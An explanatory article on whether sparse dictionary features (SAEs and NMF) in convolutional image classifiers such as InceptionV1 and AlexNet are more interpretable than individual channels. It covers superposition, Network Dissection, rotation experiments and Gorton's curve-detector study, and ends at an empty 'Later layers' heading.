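# Whether sparse dictionary features in convolutional networks are more interpretable than channels

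## What are channels and dictionary features?

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers. Each layer has its own set of small learned pattern detectors, called filters, which it applies at every position of its input. The output of one filter across all positions is a channel (many papers call it a neuron or a unit). To understand what a network computes, researchers long studied its channels one at a time, hoping each would respond to something a person could name, such as an edge at a certain angle or a dog's snout. Many channels do, but others respond to several unrelated things. Dictionary learning methods replace a layer's channels with a new set of units, called dictionary features, each meant to respond to one pattern.

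Most of the evidence on whether people find dictionary features easier to understand than channels comes from three image classifiers: InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), ResNet50 and VGG16. All three were trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes.

### The grid of activation vectors

A layer turns a photograph into a block of numbers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) depicts this block as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. For example, a deep layer of VGG16 produces a 14 × 14 grid with 512 channels, or about 100,000 numbers per photograph.

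Each channel in the block is a 14 × 14 map of where one filter responded and how strongly. Each position has an activation vector, a list of 512 numbers, one per channel, that describes the patch of the photograph the position covers. The network applies the same filters at every position, so activation vectors from different positions and different photographs are points in the same 512-dimensional space. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, use this fact to flatten the block by stacking the activation vectors of many images as the rows of one table and discarding where each came from. Dictionary learning starts from such a table.

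A direction in this space is a weighted combination of channels. A single channel is a direction with only one non-zero weight, so it lies along one of the axes. A layer with 512 channels has 512 axes and infinitely many other directions, so choosing to look at the axes first needs a justification.

Researchers study individual channels partly out of habit, borrowed from neuroscientists who had recorded from single cells in the visual cortex since the 1950s and found cells that respond to edges. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also gives a technical reason. In a space of word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), one can rotate all the vectors, undo the rotation in the next weights, and get an identical model with entirely different axes, so the original axes carry no meaning. Most convolutional layers, however, apply a rectified linear unit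 (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero in each channel separately, so a rotation before the ReLU would change the result. This makes the channels what the paper calls a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture sets these directions apart and may encourage patterns to line up with them, but doesn't guarantee it.

Interpreting single channels, where it works, is very useful because it also lets us interpret the weights between them. Each channel is a weighted sum of channels in the previous layer, followed by a ReLU, so if we know what the channels in both layers respond to, we can understand what the weights do. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, did this for curve detectors in InceptionV1, a family of channels that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The weights that build a curve detector from simpler ones are arranged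 along a curve, and Olah and colleagues set such weights by hand and got much the same behaviour.

### Polysemantic channels and superposition

The approach made little progress on channels like channel 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) generated synthetic images that activate this channel as strongly as possible while differing from one another, and got cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later described the same channel as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that it detects some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the synthetic images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

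A channel is monosemantic if it responds to a single pattern and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The images that activate a monosemantic channel can still look quite different from one another. For example, InceptionV1 has a channel for dog heads that responds whether the dog faces left or right. Whether patterns count as related is a judgement. Polysemantic channels make weights hard to interpret. If a channel with five meanings feeds another channel with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections.

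The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer encodes more patterns than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues found a suggestive case in InceptionV1, where a channel in layer mixed4c detects cars by their wheels at the bottom and windows on top. The next layer has no such channel, and the weights spread the car signal over several channels that otherwise mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish the two because cars and dogs rarely appear at the same spot.

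A layer with only two channels is enough to show the geometry. Suppose it encodes three patterns, each as a direction of length one:

| Pattern | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog snout | 1 | 0 |
| Car grille | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tree bark | 0 | 1 |

The first channel fires on snouts and grilles, and the second on grilles and bark. Both channels are polysemantic, although each pattern has its own direction. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so the patterns interfere. For example, the first channel's activation alone cannot distinguish a grille from a slightly weak snout. Interference can be much milder in a space with hundreds of dimensions, which has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles.

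Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained a tiny network to store five synthetic features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles. This depended on a ReLU at the output, which can filter out small amounts of interference; a purely linear network never stored more than two. Elhage and colleagues said it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

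Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause, as the post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* argues. If the table above did not include bark, the layer would encode two patterns with two channels, so there would be no superposition. The first channel would still fire on both snouts and grilles, perhaps because training settled on a solution in which the patterns do not line up with individual channels. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarizes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed mathematically that random initial weights can leave some neurons polysemantic even when there are more neurons than features. The post adds that correlated patterns may share a neuron, and that some computations inherently mix their inputs.

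*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a small language model, shows that cross-entropy loss can favor a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to more than one pattern. In its example, a neuron can only be on or off, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive patterns A, B, C and D each call for a different prediction. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network predicts A perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy too, so the argument is also relevant to them.

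The remedy depends on the cause. If the patterns are few but lie off the axes, a better choice of directions will separate them, with no more directions than channels. Superposition requires more directions than channels. In the last case, A and B produce the same activation, so no dictionary for that layer can tell them apart.

### How a dictionary replaces the channels

A dictionary is a set of directions whose sparse combinations approximate the activation vectors of a layer. "Sparse" means that only a few directions take part in any one combination. Bricken and colleagues write the approximation as

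x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is an activation vector, b a constant offset, dᵢ the i-th direction (of length one) and fᵢ(x) a number, zero or positive, that gives how active the i-th feature is. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the same equation to the grid of activation vectors in a convolutional network.

With more directions than channels, the equation has more than one solution. In the two-channel layer, if the activation vector at some position is (0.8, 0.6), the codes "grille = 1" and "snout = 0.8 and bark = 0.6" both rebuild it exactly. Both have zero reconstruction error, so we cannot use that error to choose between them.

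The usual way to decide is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. Its encoder computes the activities and its decoder puts the vector back together:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b

The columns of the matrix W_dec are the directions dᵢ. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give as the standard baseline, training minimizes

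L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all activities times a constant λ that the experimenter chooses. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by stretching the directions and shrinking the activities to match. For the vector (0.8, 0.6), the activities sum to 1.0 with "grille = 1" and to 1.4 with "snout 0.8 plus bark 0.6". If grille has an activity g between 0 and 1, and snout and bark supply the rest, the sum is 1.4 − 0.4g. The penalty is therefore lowest at g = 1, when only grille is active.

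It would also pick grille if the photograph showed a snout at strength 0.8 against a tree trunk at strength 0.6, because both scenes produce the same activation vector. The penalty rests on the assumption that one pattern is a more likely cause than two, which is correct only to the extent that patterns in the world are sparse.

A dictionary feature consists of a direction and a rule for calculating how active the feature is. If the rule only measured how far an activation vector points along the grille direction, a pure snout, (1, 0), would score 0.8 and look like a fairly strong grille. An encoder can do better with the rule ReLU(2.5 × channel 1 + 2.5 × channel 2 − 2.5), which gives 1 for a grille and 0 for a snout or for bark when each appears at strength 1. Even a good encoder is an approximation, however, because a snout at double strength would still activate the grille feature.

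The L1 penalty has a known side effect: it pulls every activity toward zero, including those that ought to be large. In the example, minimizing the full loss gives grille an activity of 1 − λ/2, slightly too small. Gao and colleagues, who worked on language models, avoid this with the TopK variant, an idea they take from Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). The encoder keeps the k largest activities and sets all others to zero:

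f(x) = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, ‖x − x̂‖², and the experimenter sets the number of active features, k, directly instead of tuning λ. With k = 1 in the two-channel layer, only the grille feature can reconstruct (0.8, 0.6). Versions for vision models, such as the one in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), apply a ReLU before the selection so that no feature has a negative activity.

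An autoencoder can achieve a low loss without learning a good dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large autoencoder with one active feature at a time could reconstruct every vector perfectly by spreading its directions densely over the space. Such a dictionary would have no structure worth interpreting.

Non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF, is the older method, and the one behind the largest human experiments on convolutional networks. It takes the table A, with n activation vectors as rows and c channels as columns, and looks for two smaller tables, Z (n × k) and D (c × k), that solve

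minimize ‖A − Z Dᵀ‖² subject to Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

where the norm sums the squared errors over all entries. The k columns of D are the directions, and each row of Z holds the activities for one activation vector. The rows need not be single positions: Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, cut images into crops and average the activation vectors over each crop first.

NMF suits activations after a ReLU because these are never negative, so a sum of non-negative parts can rebuild them. Collins and colleagues contrast NMF, whose parts only add, with principal component analysis, whose components have positive and negative entries that cancel one another when added. This cancellation makes a single component hard to read. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) prefer NMF to SAEs because an SAE can learn directions with negative entries,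 which point where no activation after a ReLU can lie. They also find NMF more stable and less sensitive to training settings.

Although NMF and SAEs are both described as learning dictionaries, they differ in sparsity and size. NMF has no sparsity penalty, though its codes tend to be sparse because of the non-negativity constraint, as Fel and colleagues note. Its k is normally far smaller than the number of channels, while SAEs usually have several times more features than channels. On the full two-channel layer with k = 2, NMF's only exact solution is the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), the original channels. Finding anything finer with so few directions requires narrowing the set of images, for instance to those that the network assigns to one class, as Fel and colleagues do. On images with only snouts and grilles, the directions for snout and grille are an exact solution, but so are the two channels,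 and both score equally well on the objective. Results for NMF and for SAEs are therefore evidence about different things and cannot be substituted for each other.

### Recognizable, monosemantic, used

The claim that dictionary features are "more interpretable" can mean at least three things. The first is that people recognize a common pattern in a feature's exemplars, which are the dataset images, or crops of them, that activate it, usually those that activate it most strongly. Colin and colleagues call this visual coherence and define it by a test in which people must identify the pattern and then find it again in new images. The second is that the feature responds to only one thing across all possible inputs. The third is that later layers use the feature to reach the classification.

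A channel can be easy to recognize from its strongest exemplars and still be polysemantic. In the two-channel layer, if snouts, grilles and bark all appear at strength 1, snouts activate the first channel at 1.0 and grilles activate it at 0.8. With enough snouts in the dataset, the strongest exemplars are all snouts. People would recognize the pattern at once and pass any test built from those images, but the channel also responds to grilles, which only its weaker activations show. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) therefore sorted images at many levels of activation in *Curve Detectors* before they concluded that any second function of the curve-detecting channels must be rare.

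A channel can also respond to one thing and still be hard to interpret. InceptionV1 has channels that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which probably helps to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues say these channels puzzled them at first, although each turned out to do one simple thing. A feature could be perfectly monosemantic and respond to something people have no word for and perhaps cannot see, such as a trace left by image processing.

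SAE training does not take into account whether the network uses a direction. Bricken and colleagues observe that their autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on a direction's effect on the model's output, so those effects can serve as an independent check. A direction can help reconstruct activation vectors even if the next layer's weights give it almost no influence. Fel and colleagues therefore warn that the concepts that make sense to people may not be the ones a model uses to classify, and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about features whose top images look coherent. Colin and colleagues test for use separately by measuring how sensitive the class score is to each channel and feature in their experiments.

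Much of the literature treats one of these claims as if it implied another. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of how well people understand vision models, assumes that SAEs recover monosemantic directions and therefore uses them to avoid the problems with channels. The same paper identifies a different conflation in Network Dissection, an earlier method that scores channels by their overlap with labelled concepts. It points out that how well a channel matches a label does not always correspond to how much sense it makes to people.

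The first question is whether people see a common pattern in the exemplars of a convolutional layer's dictionary features more reliably than in those of its channels, and whether automated scores match their judgments. If so, the cause still has to be found. The features may respond to fewer unrelated things. But we would also expect a higher success rate in the test if the experimenter picked the more readable features, showed images that resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the feature, or relied on a score that rewards such resemblance.

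## Are channels more interpretable than arbitrary directions?

A dictionary replaces a layer's channels with other directions, so we first need to know how interpretable channels are compared with random directions. If the two were equally interpretable, channels would be a weak baseline. Early evidence suggested that they were. Later tests mostly contradict this, though they also show that channels leave a lot of room for improvement.

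### The random-direction claim

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that single units in the higher layers of a network are no more meaningful than random combinations of them. For each unit they inspected, they collected the held-out images that activated it most. They did the same for random directions v, choosing the images x with the largest ⟨φ(x), v⟩, where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector. They tested a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. In both networks, the images chosen for a given unit or random direction seemed to belong together. Among the digits, the images for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left.

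The evidence from Szegedy and colleagues consists of a few rows of images and the researchers' impressions of them, with no score and no independent raters. Almost any direction might also pass this test. A trained layer tends to give similar activation vectors to similar images, so the images that activate any direction most strongly are likely to resemble one another somehow. Someone who looks for a common property in ten images of the digit 2 will find one. Szegedy and colleagues noted that such an analysis covers only a particular subset of inputs and does not explain the behavior on the rest.

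### Counting concept detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual inspection with a score. They assembled Broden, a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colors and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. The method treats each channel as if it were trying to mark those pixels:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's map.
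2. Find the threshold Tₖ that channel k exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold. This gives a mask, Mₖ.
4. Compare the mask with the labelled pixels L_c of every concept c, using the intersection over union (IoU), summed over images: IoU = Σ|Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ|Mₖ ∪ L_c|.
5. If the best concept for the channel has an IoU above 0.04, count the channel as a detector of that concept.
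6. Count the different concepts that have at least one detector. Ten channels for dogs add one to this total.

An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of the networks. They also asked people to check the labels. In conv5, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions that other people had written for the same channels. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human descriptions.

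To test the random-direction claim, Bau and colleagues rotated the 256-channel conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs from 205 kinds of scene. They replaced each activation vector f(x) with Qf(x), where Q is a random orthogonal matrix, so that each unit in the rotated layer is a weighted sum of all 256 channels. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ recovers f(x). If concepts appeared along most directions, the rotated units should match about as many concepts as the channels do.

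Bau and colleagues found that rotating the channels by a matrix Q gave directions that matched 80% fewer concepts. They also tried partial rotations, Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the channels unchanged and α = 1 is the full rotation. The number of matched concepts fell steadily as α grew.

The same group replicated the result in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). They applied the full rotation ten times each to an AlexNet trained on Places365, a related collection with 365 kinds of scene, and to one trained on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both networks, and it fell more in the Places365 network, which had more to begin with. When they retrained the layers after the last convolutional one, accuracy on Places365 was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so a network can learn from rotated activations and classify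 almost as well with far fewer interpretable units.

Zhou and colleagues also found a case that helps explain the earlier impression. The strongest exemplars for one rotated unit consistently showed heads, but over the whole dataset the unit overlapped with heads less well than the best channel did. Random directions can therefore look interpretable in their top images but do worse on the rest. *Feature Visualization* similarly reports that random directions in InceptionV1 often seemed interpretable, but less often than channels. It gives no rates, and the random directions it shows were hand-picked for being interpretable.

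### Why a ReLU favors the channel axes

Because the ReLU acts on each channel separately, a rotation *before* it can destroy information. Suppose we rotate the two-channel layer by 45 degrees. Bark at strength 1.2 becomes (−0.85, 0.85). Bark at strength 1 with a faint snout at 0.2 becomes (−0.57, 0.85). The ReLU turns both into (0, 0.85), so later layers receive the same input with or without the snout. Without the rotation, the ReLU would have left the two vectors distinct.

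The same cutoff can also be useful to the network. If the weights into a channel are positive for snouts and negative for bark, the ReLU keeps the channel at exactly zero when there is only bark. A diagonal direction has no cutoff of its own, so it is zero only if the channels it combines are all zero or cancel out.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether retraining can compensate for a rotation applied before the nonlinearity. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, applied a random rotation to one layer, froze it and retrained every later layer. They then did the same to each following layer in turn. Accuracy fell substantially, about as much as if they had left the frozen layers untrained. This is compatible with the retraining result of Zhou and colleagues,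 who rotated the activations *after* the ReLU, where the next layer's weights can undo the rotation.

A more direct test is to change which axes the activation function acts on. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) did this in small networks, including an autoencoder for handwritten digits. After training, the activations clustered around the axes the function acted on. When these differed from the standard axes, no activations clustered around the standard ones.

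*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) offers an argument for why channels should be interpretable. In a two-channel layer, the ReLU moves any vector with a positive first entry and a negative second one onto the first axis, so the first channel has to represent all such inputs on its own. Klindt and colleagues therefore expected channels that are often active alone to be easier to interpret. In a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, channels that tended to be active along with the rest of the layer did score lower on their automated index of interpretability. This is only a correlation, but it fits the argument.

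Special axes could still differ between networks. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, paired up the channels of separately trained networks and measured how well the pairs correlated. The match got worse as they rotated one network by Q^α, even when the two had different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) or different training images. In ResNet20, however, Brown and colleagues found that the channels of two trained networks matched less well than those of two untrained ones, except in the narrowest networks, and that widening the networks barely changed the match. Both results can be true, since channels may match better than rotated axes and still not match well. Khosla and Williams add that they cannot identify a meaning for most hidden units, even though the network needs them.

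Training choices also seem to matter. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalization, which standardizes each channel's activations during training, to AlexNet, the number of detectors dropped considerably. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. ResNets use batch normalization throughout, so the 80% figure from AlexNet may not apply to them.

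### Concepts spread over several channels

The rotation experiment compares channels only with random directions, so it can show that channels are a special basis but not that they are better than directions someone has searched for. In the two-channel layer, the axes coincide with the snout and bark directions, while a random rotation will usually miss all three patterns. The channels easily do better in that comparison, even though the car grille direction, (0.8, 0.6), lies on neither axis.

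Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, searched for better directions with the help of labels. They used Broden to study an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and for each concept they learned one weight per channel. Their predicted mask for an image x is

M(x; w) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

where Aₖ(x) is the map of channel k, the bracket is 1 wherever the channel exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A pixel counts as part of the concept if the result is above ½. Setting all weights but one to zero gives back the single-channel test. Fong and Vedaldi did this for 682 concepts with pixel labels. For a larger set of 1,189 concepts, they trained similar combinations to tell whether the concept was anywhere in the image. They then compared each combination with the best single channel on images they had held out. The combination did at least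 as well for most concepts in every layer:

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Telling whether it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

The exceptions are mostly cases where the search failed to find a good combination. Of the 133 concepts in conv5 for which the combination was worse at detecting whether the concept was present, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples, which is too few to fit 256 weights. Very small objects also caused problems in the pixel task.

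Most concepts did not need the whole layer. When Fong and Vedaldi limited the number of conv5 channels in the pixel task, performance peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colors. Looking at single channels still has some use, because for about 82% of concepts in conv5, channels that did well alone also tended to get larger positive weights in the combination.

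They also found that concepts share channels. One conv5 channel responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Some sharing is unavoidable with 682 labels and only 256 channels, and it doesn't make a channel polysemantic. "Torso of a farm animal" is arguably one pattern that fits three labels. The directions for different concepts overlap too. Those for dog and cat have a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 would mean that they were identical. This is about as close as snout and grille are in the two-channel layer, but dogs and cats look alike, so the overlap alone is not evidence of superposition.

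Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec shows that some directions are better than channels for a given label, but they did not ask whether people would understand these combinations of channels more easily than single channels. A dictionary has the harder task of finding its directions without labels. Klindt and colleagues did find directions without labels that beat channels, as measured by their automated index.

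### What concept masks miss

Network Dissection can only identify patterns that Broden has a label for, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. Broden's labels cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colors, so a curve detector like those in InceptionV1 has no label of its own, however cleanly it responds. This partly explains the low acceptance rate in AlexNet's first layer, since few of Broden's color and texture labels describe what those channels do. The method sometimes assigns a related label instead, such as "crosswalk" for a conv4 channel that people described as "horizontal lines".

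The fixed threshold also causes the method to miss channels that respond to common colors. Each mask covers only about 0.5% of the area, so its IoU with a color that fills more than an eighth of all pixels must stay below 0.04, even if the channel responds only to that color.

The method can also overstate how interpretable channels are. It gives each channel only its best label, so a polysemantic channel can still count as interpretable. Bau and colleagues show one in a GoogLeNet trained on Places365 that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. The threshold also hides what a channel responds to when it is only moderately active. Fong and Vedaldi found many images that contained a concept but did not push that concept's best channel above the threshold. They therefore proposed showing examples from every tenth of the range of scores instead of only the highest-scoring ones. For dogs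 and airplanes, the masks from combinations of channels were informative even near the bottom of the range, while those from single channels made sense only near the top.

*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses Network Dissection and two versions of Net2Vec as its baselines. Broden's limited vocabulary also matters for the rotation result, because the human raters judged only the original channels. If some rotated units responded to a consistent pattern without a Broden label, nobody would have noticed, so the 80% drop may overstate the advantage of channels. Dictionary features face the same problem, because a method that looks for new directions may well find patterns that nobody has labelled.

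## How do dictionary features and channels compare in InceptionV1?

InceptionV1 is a natural place to compare features and channels because researchers had already examined every channel in its first five layers by hand and sorted most of them into families, such as curve detectors. Gorton trained SAEs on the same five layers and found features that were easier to describe than the channels that contribute to them. However, the evidence consists of examples. Gorton believes they are typical but does not try to show this systematically, and calls the study a very early report. The study includes no human ratings and no figure for the share of features or channels that are interpretable.

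### How Gorton trained and inspected the dictionaries

All five SAEs used an L1 penalty, with a different constant λ and a different number of features per channel depending on the layer:

| Layer | Part of the layer used | Features per channel | λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv2d0 | all | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| conv2d1 | all | 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| conv2d2 | all | 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
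| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

From mixed3a onward, each layer of InceptionV1 has parallel branches with filters of different sizes, whose channels are joined at the end. To save computation, Gorton used only one branch in each of the last two layers studied. Gorton chose the 5×5 branch for mixed3b based on *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021), which found all 30 of the layer's curve-related channels in that branch, although it has only 96 of the 480 channels. With eight features per channel, the dictionary for this branch has 768 features.

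Most positions in a photograph, such as those in the background, produce small activation vectors. Gorton therefore sampled ten positions per ImageNet image, with larger activation vectors more likely to be chosen. Each SAE trained on 5 billion vectors in total, over about 500 passes through the data. This sampling gives strongly activated parts of an image more influence on the dictionary, so the features might be less reliable where activations are small.

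Gorton set each displayed feature beside the channel most similar to it. For both, Gorton showed exemplars and a synthetic image that strongly activates the unit. The exemplars were images drawn at random from each of ten equal intervals between zero and the highest observed activation, so readers can check the weaker activations too.

Gorton also had to make sure the network was the one earlier researchers had studied. The copy of InceptionV1 in the software library for synthetic images had a slightly different normalization step from the original, which significantly changed the network's behavior. Gorton corrected the copy, so the old descriptions of channels still apply.

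### Channels that split into several features

The researchers who sorted the channels into families could not classify channel 44 in conv2d1. Gorton's SAE divides it among features for brightness gradients at various orientations, color contrast and complex Gabor patterns (edges at a certain angle, largely regardless of their exact position or which side is dark). One of these, feature 196, responds fairly consistently to a brightness gradient at every level of activation. In this case, the features do seem to replace a confusing mixture with patterns a person can name.

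Channel 376 in mixed3b was less confusing to begin with. It responds to boundaries, and more strongly if there is fur on one side. The SAE appears to split it into a general boundary detector, feature 95, and a feature for boundaries with fur at the same orientation. Since both features detect boundaries, the channel was arguably close to monosemantic already, and people might well have recognized the pattern in its exemplars. The features add precision. A larger dictionary could perhaps divide boundaries further by what lies next to them, and each division would produce another feature that is easy to describe.

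Gorton's most striking example is channel 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves in two different orientations. Earlier researchers had listed it as a double-curve detector that was probably polysemantic. The SAE represents it mainly with three features. Two of them each respond to a curve in one orientation, as we would hope if the channel held two patterns in superposition. The third responds to both orientations, like the channel itself.

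To show one feature per layer, Gorton chose features that looked interpretable and then found the channel most similar to each. This favors the features because it leaves out interpretable channels whose most similar feature is hard to interpret. The examples show that an SAE can separate patterns that a channel mixes, but not how often it does so or how often its features are harder to interpret than the channels.

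### The leftover double curve

Gorton suspected that the leftover double-curve feature was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with larger L1 penalties to test this. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell, while those of the two single-curve features rose.

An L1 penalty pulls all activities toward zero, so the decline of the double-curve feature would mean little by itself. The rise of the other two features is more informative, because it suggests that they now represent some of what the double-curve feature did. As with the car grille in the two-channel layer, the penalty is lower when one feature replaces two. An SAE that represents one curve partly with the double-curve feature and partly with a single-curve feature can reduce the penalty by using only the single-curve feature. With a small λ, this reduction has little effect on the loss,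 so a leftover double-curve feature may survive training.

The same penalty would favor the double-curve feature if the two curves usually appeared together. If their directions are at right angles and both curves are present at strength 1, two single-curve features incur a penalty of 2, but one feature that points halfway between them can represent the same vector with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Gorton's result therefore suggests that the images that activate channel 359 mostly contain one curve or the other, though the study did not check this directly.

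The number of patterns that channel 359 seems to contain thus depends on a constant that the experimenter chose. With Gorton's default λ, we would count three features, one of which looks polysemantic, but that one fades with a larger λ. Two separate curves are the more plausible answer, but Gorton expected that answer before running the test. We also can't choose λ just by looking for the cleanest features, because a larger penalty generally makes the reconstruction worse, and the paper does not report how much accuracy was lost to get the cleaner split. The test also tracks only maximum activations for one channel, so the double-curve feature could still be active often at a low level.

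### New curve detectors

The paper's title refers to curve detectors that have no channel of their own. Gorton measured how features and channels respond to drawn curves of many orientations and radii, using a test that Cammarata and colleagues had developed for channels. Some features closely matched the known curve channels, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. This is the most systematic comparison in the paper, but it doesn't measure whether people understand the features or channels. The known curve channels were already easy to interpret, so the features improve on them mainly by covering more orientations.

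Later work raises doubts about whether the new detectors are separate from one another. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that InceptionV1 represents orientation as a continuous variable. They used a dictionary whose units are blocks of several directions instead of single directions. One block of 16 directions stayed active for curves at every orientation, and the position within the block indicated the curve's orientation. On this account, channels divide the range of orientations coarsely and SAE features divide it more finely, so the number of curve features is an artifact of the SAE, even if each feature is easy to describe.

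The same analysis offers another explanation for some channels that respond to two orientations. Three components account for 89% of the variation in the block's output as a curve rotates, and the second of them repeats every 180 degrees. A channel that responds to this component will respond to a curve and to the same curve rotated 180 degrees. Such a channel responds to one part of a single structure, though it may appear to combine two unrelated patterns. This could explain channel 359 only if its two orientations are about 180 degrees apart.

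Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied this slicing in a simpler setting by training SAEs with an L1 penalty on points around a circle. Adding features kept lowering the loss until there were dozens, because each feature could cover a shorter arc. They also tested circles and spheres with varying activation strength, which they consider more realistic, and there the improvement stopped at about two features per dimension.

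It is unclear which of these cases is closer to InceptionV1. Michaud and colleagues also trained an SAE with 7,680 features on all of mixed3b, and found that a meaningful fraction of the features pointed in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbor. Either slicing or duplicate features would produce this pattern, and an L1 penalty does little to discourage duplicates. In both cases, a count of interpretable features partly reflects the size of the dictionary. Ten near-identical curve detectors would add ten to the count, but we would learn little more about the network from them than from one.

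### Features that span branches

In an appendix added after publication, Gorton corrected an earlier assumption that each feature would be confined to the branch with the most suitable filter size. Gorton trained an SAE on all branches of mixed3b together and calculated how much of each feature's direction lay in the 5×5 branch, counting only positive weights. The share ranged from nearly zero to about 80%, and many features seemed to be spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, in line with what Voss and colleagues had found for channels.

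According to Gorton, the correction does not invalidate the features in the original study, but SAEs trained on one branch will miss other features. The original findings seem safest for the curve detectors. Features that depend more on other branches could be less distinct. If the two channels of the snout-and-grille layer belonged to different branches, for example, an SAE trained on only the first branch could not distinguish a grille from a slightly weak snout. Some features that look polysemantic in a single-branch dictionary might therefore be clearer in one trained on the whole layer.

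Training on the whole layer does not guarantee features that sort clearly into families. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton plotted the features of a whole-layer SAE for mixed3b so that similar directions lay close together. The plot showed meaningful structure within families such as the curve detectors, but the families themselves were hard to tell apart. Gorton then trained a different kind of dictionary to predict the activations for rotated and mirrored versions of an image from the activations for the original. Its features formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families researchers had defined by hand.

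Some of this improvement may come from how Gorton measured similarity. For the new dictionary, Gorton counted two features as similar if rotating or mirroring one made it resemble the other, so curve detectors at different orientations would be grouped together. For the ordinary SAE, Gorton compared the directions without rotating or mirroring them. The plots also show only how features relate to one another, not whether a person can understand any one of them.

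### Later layers

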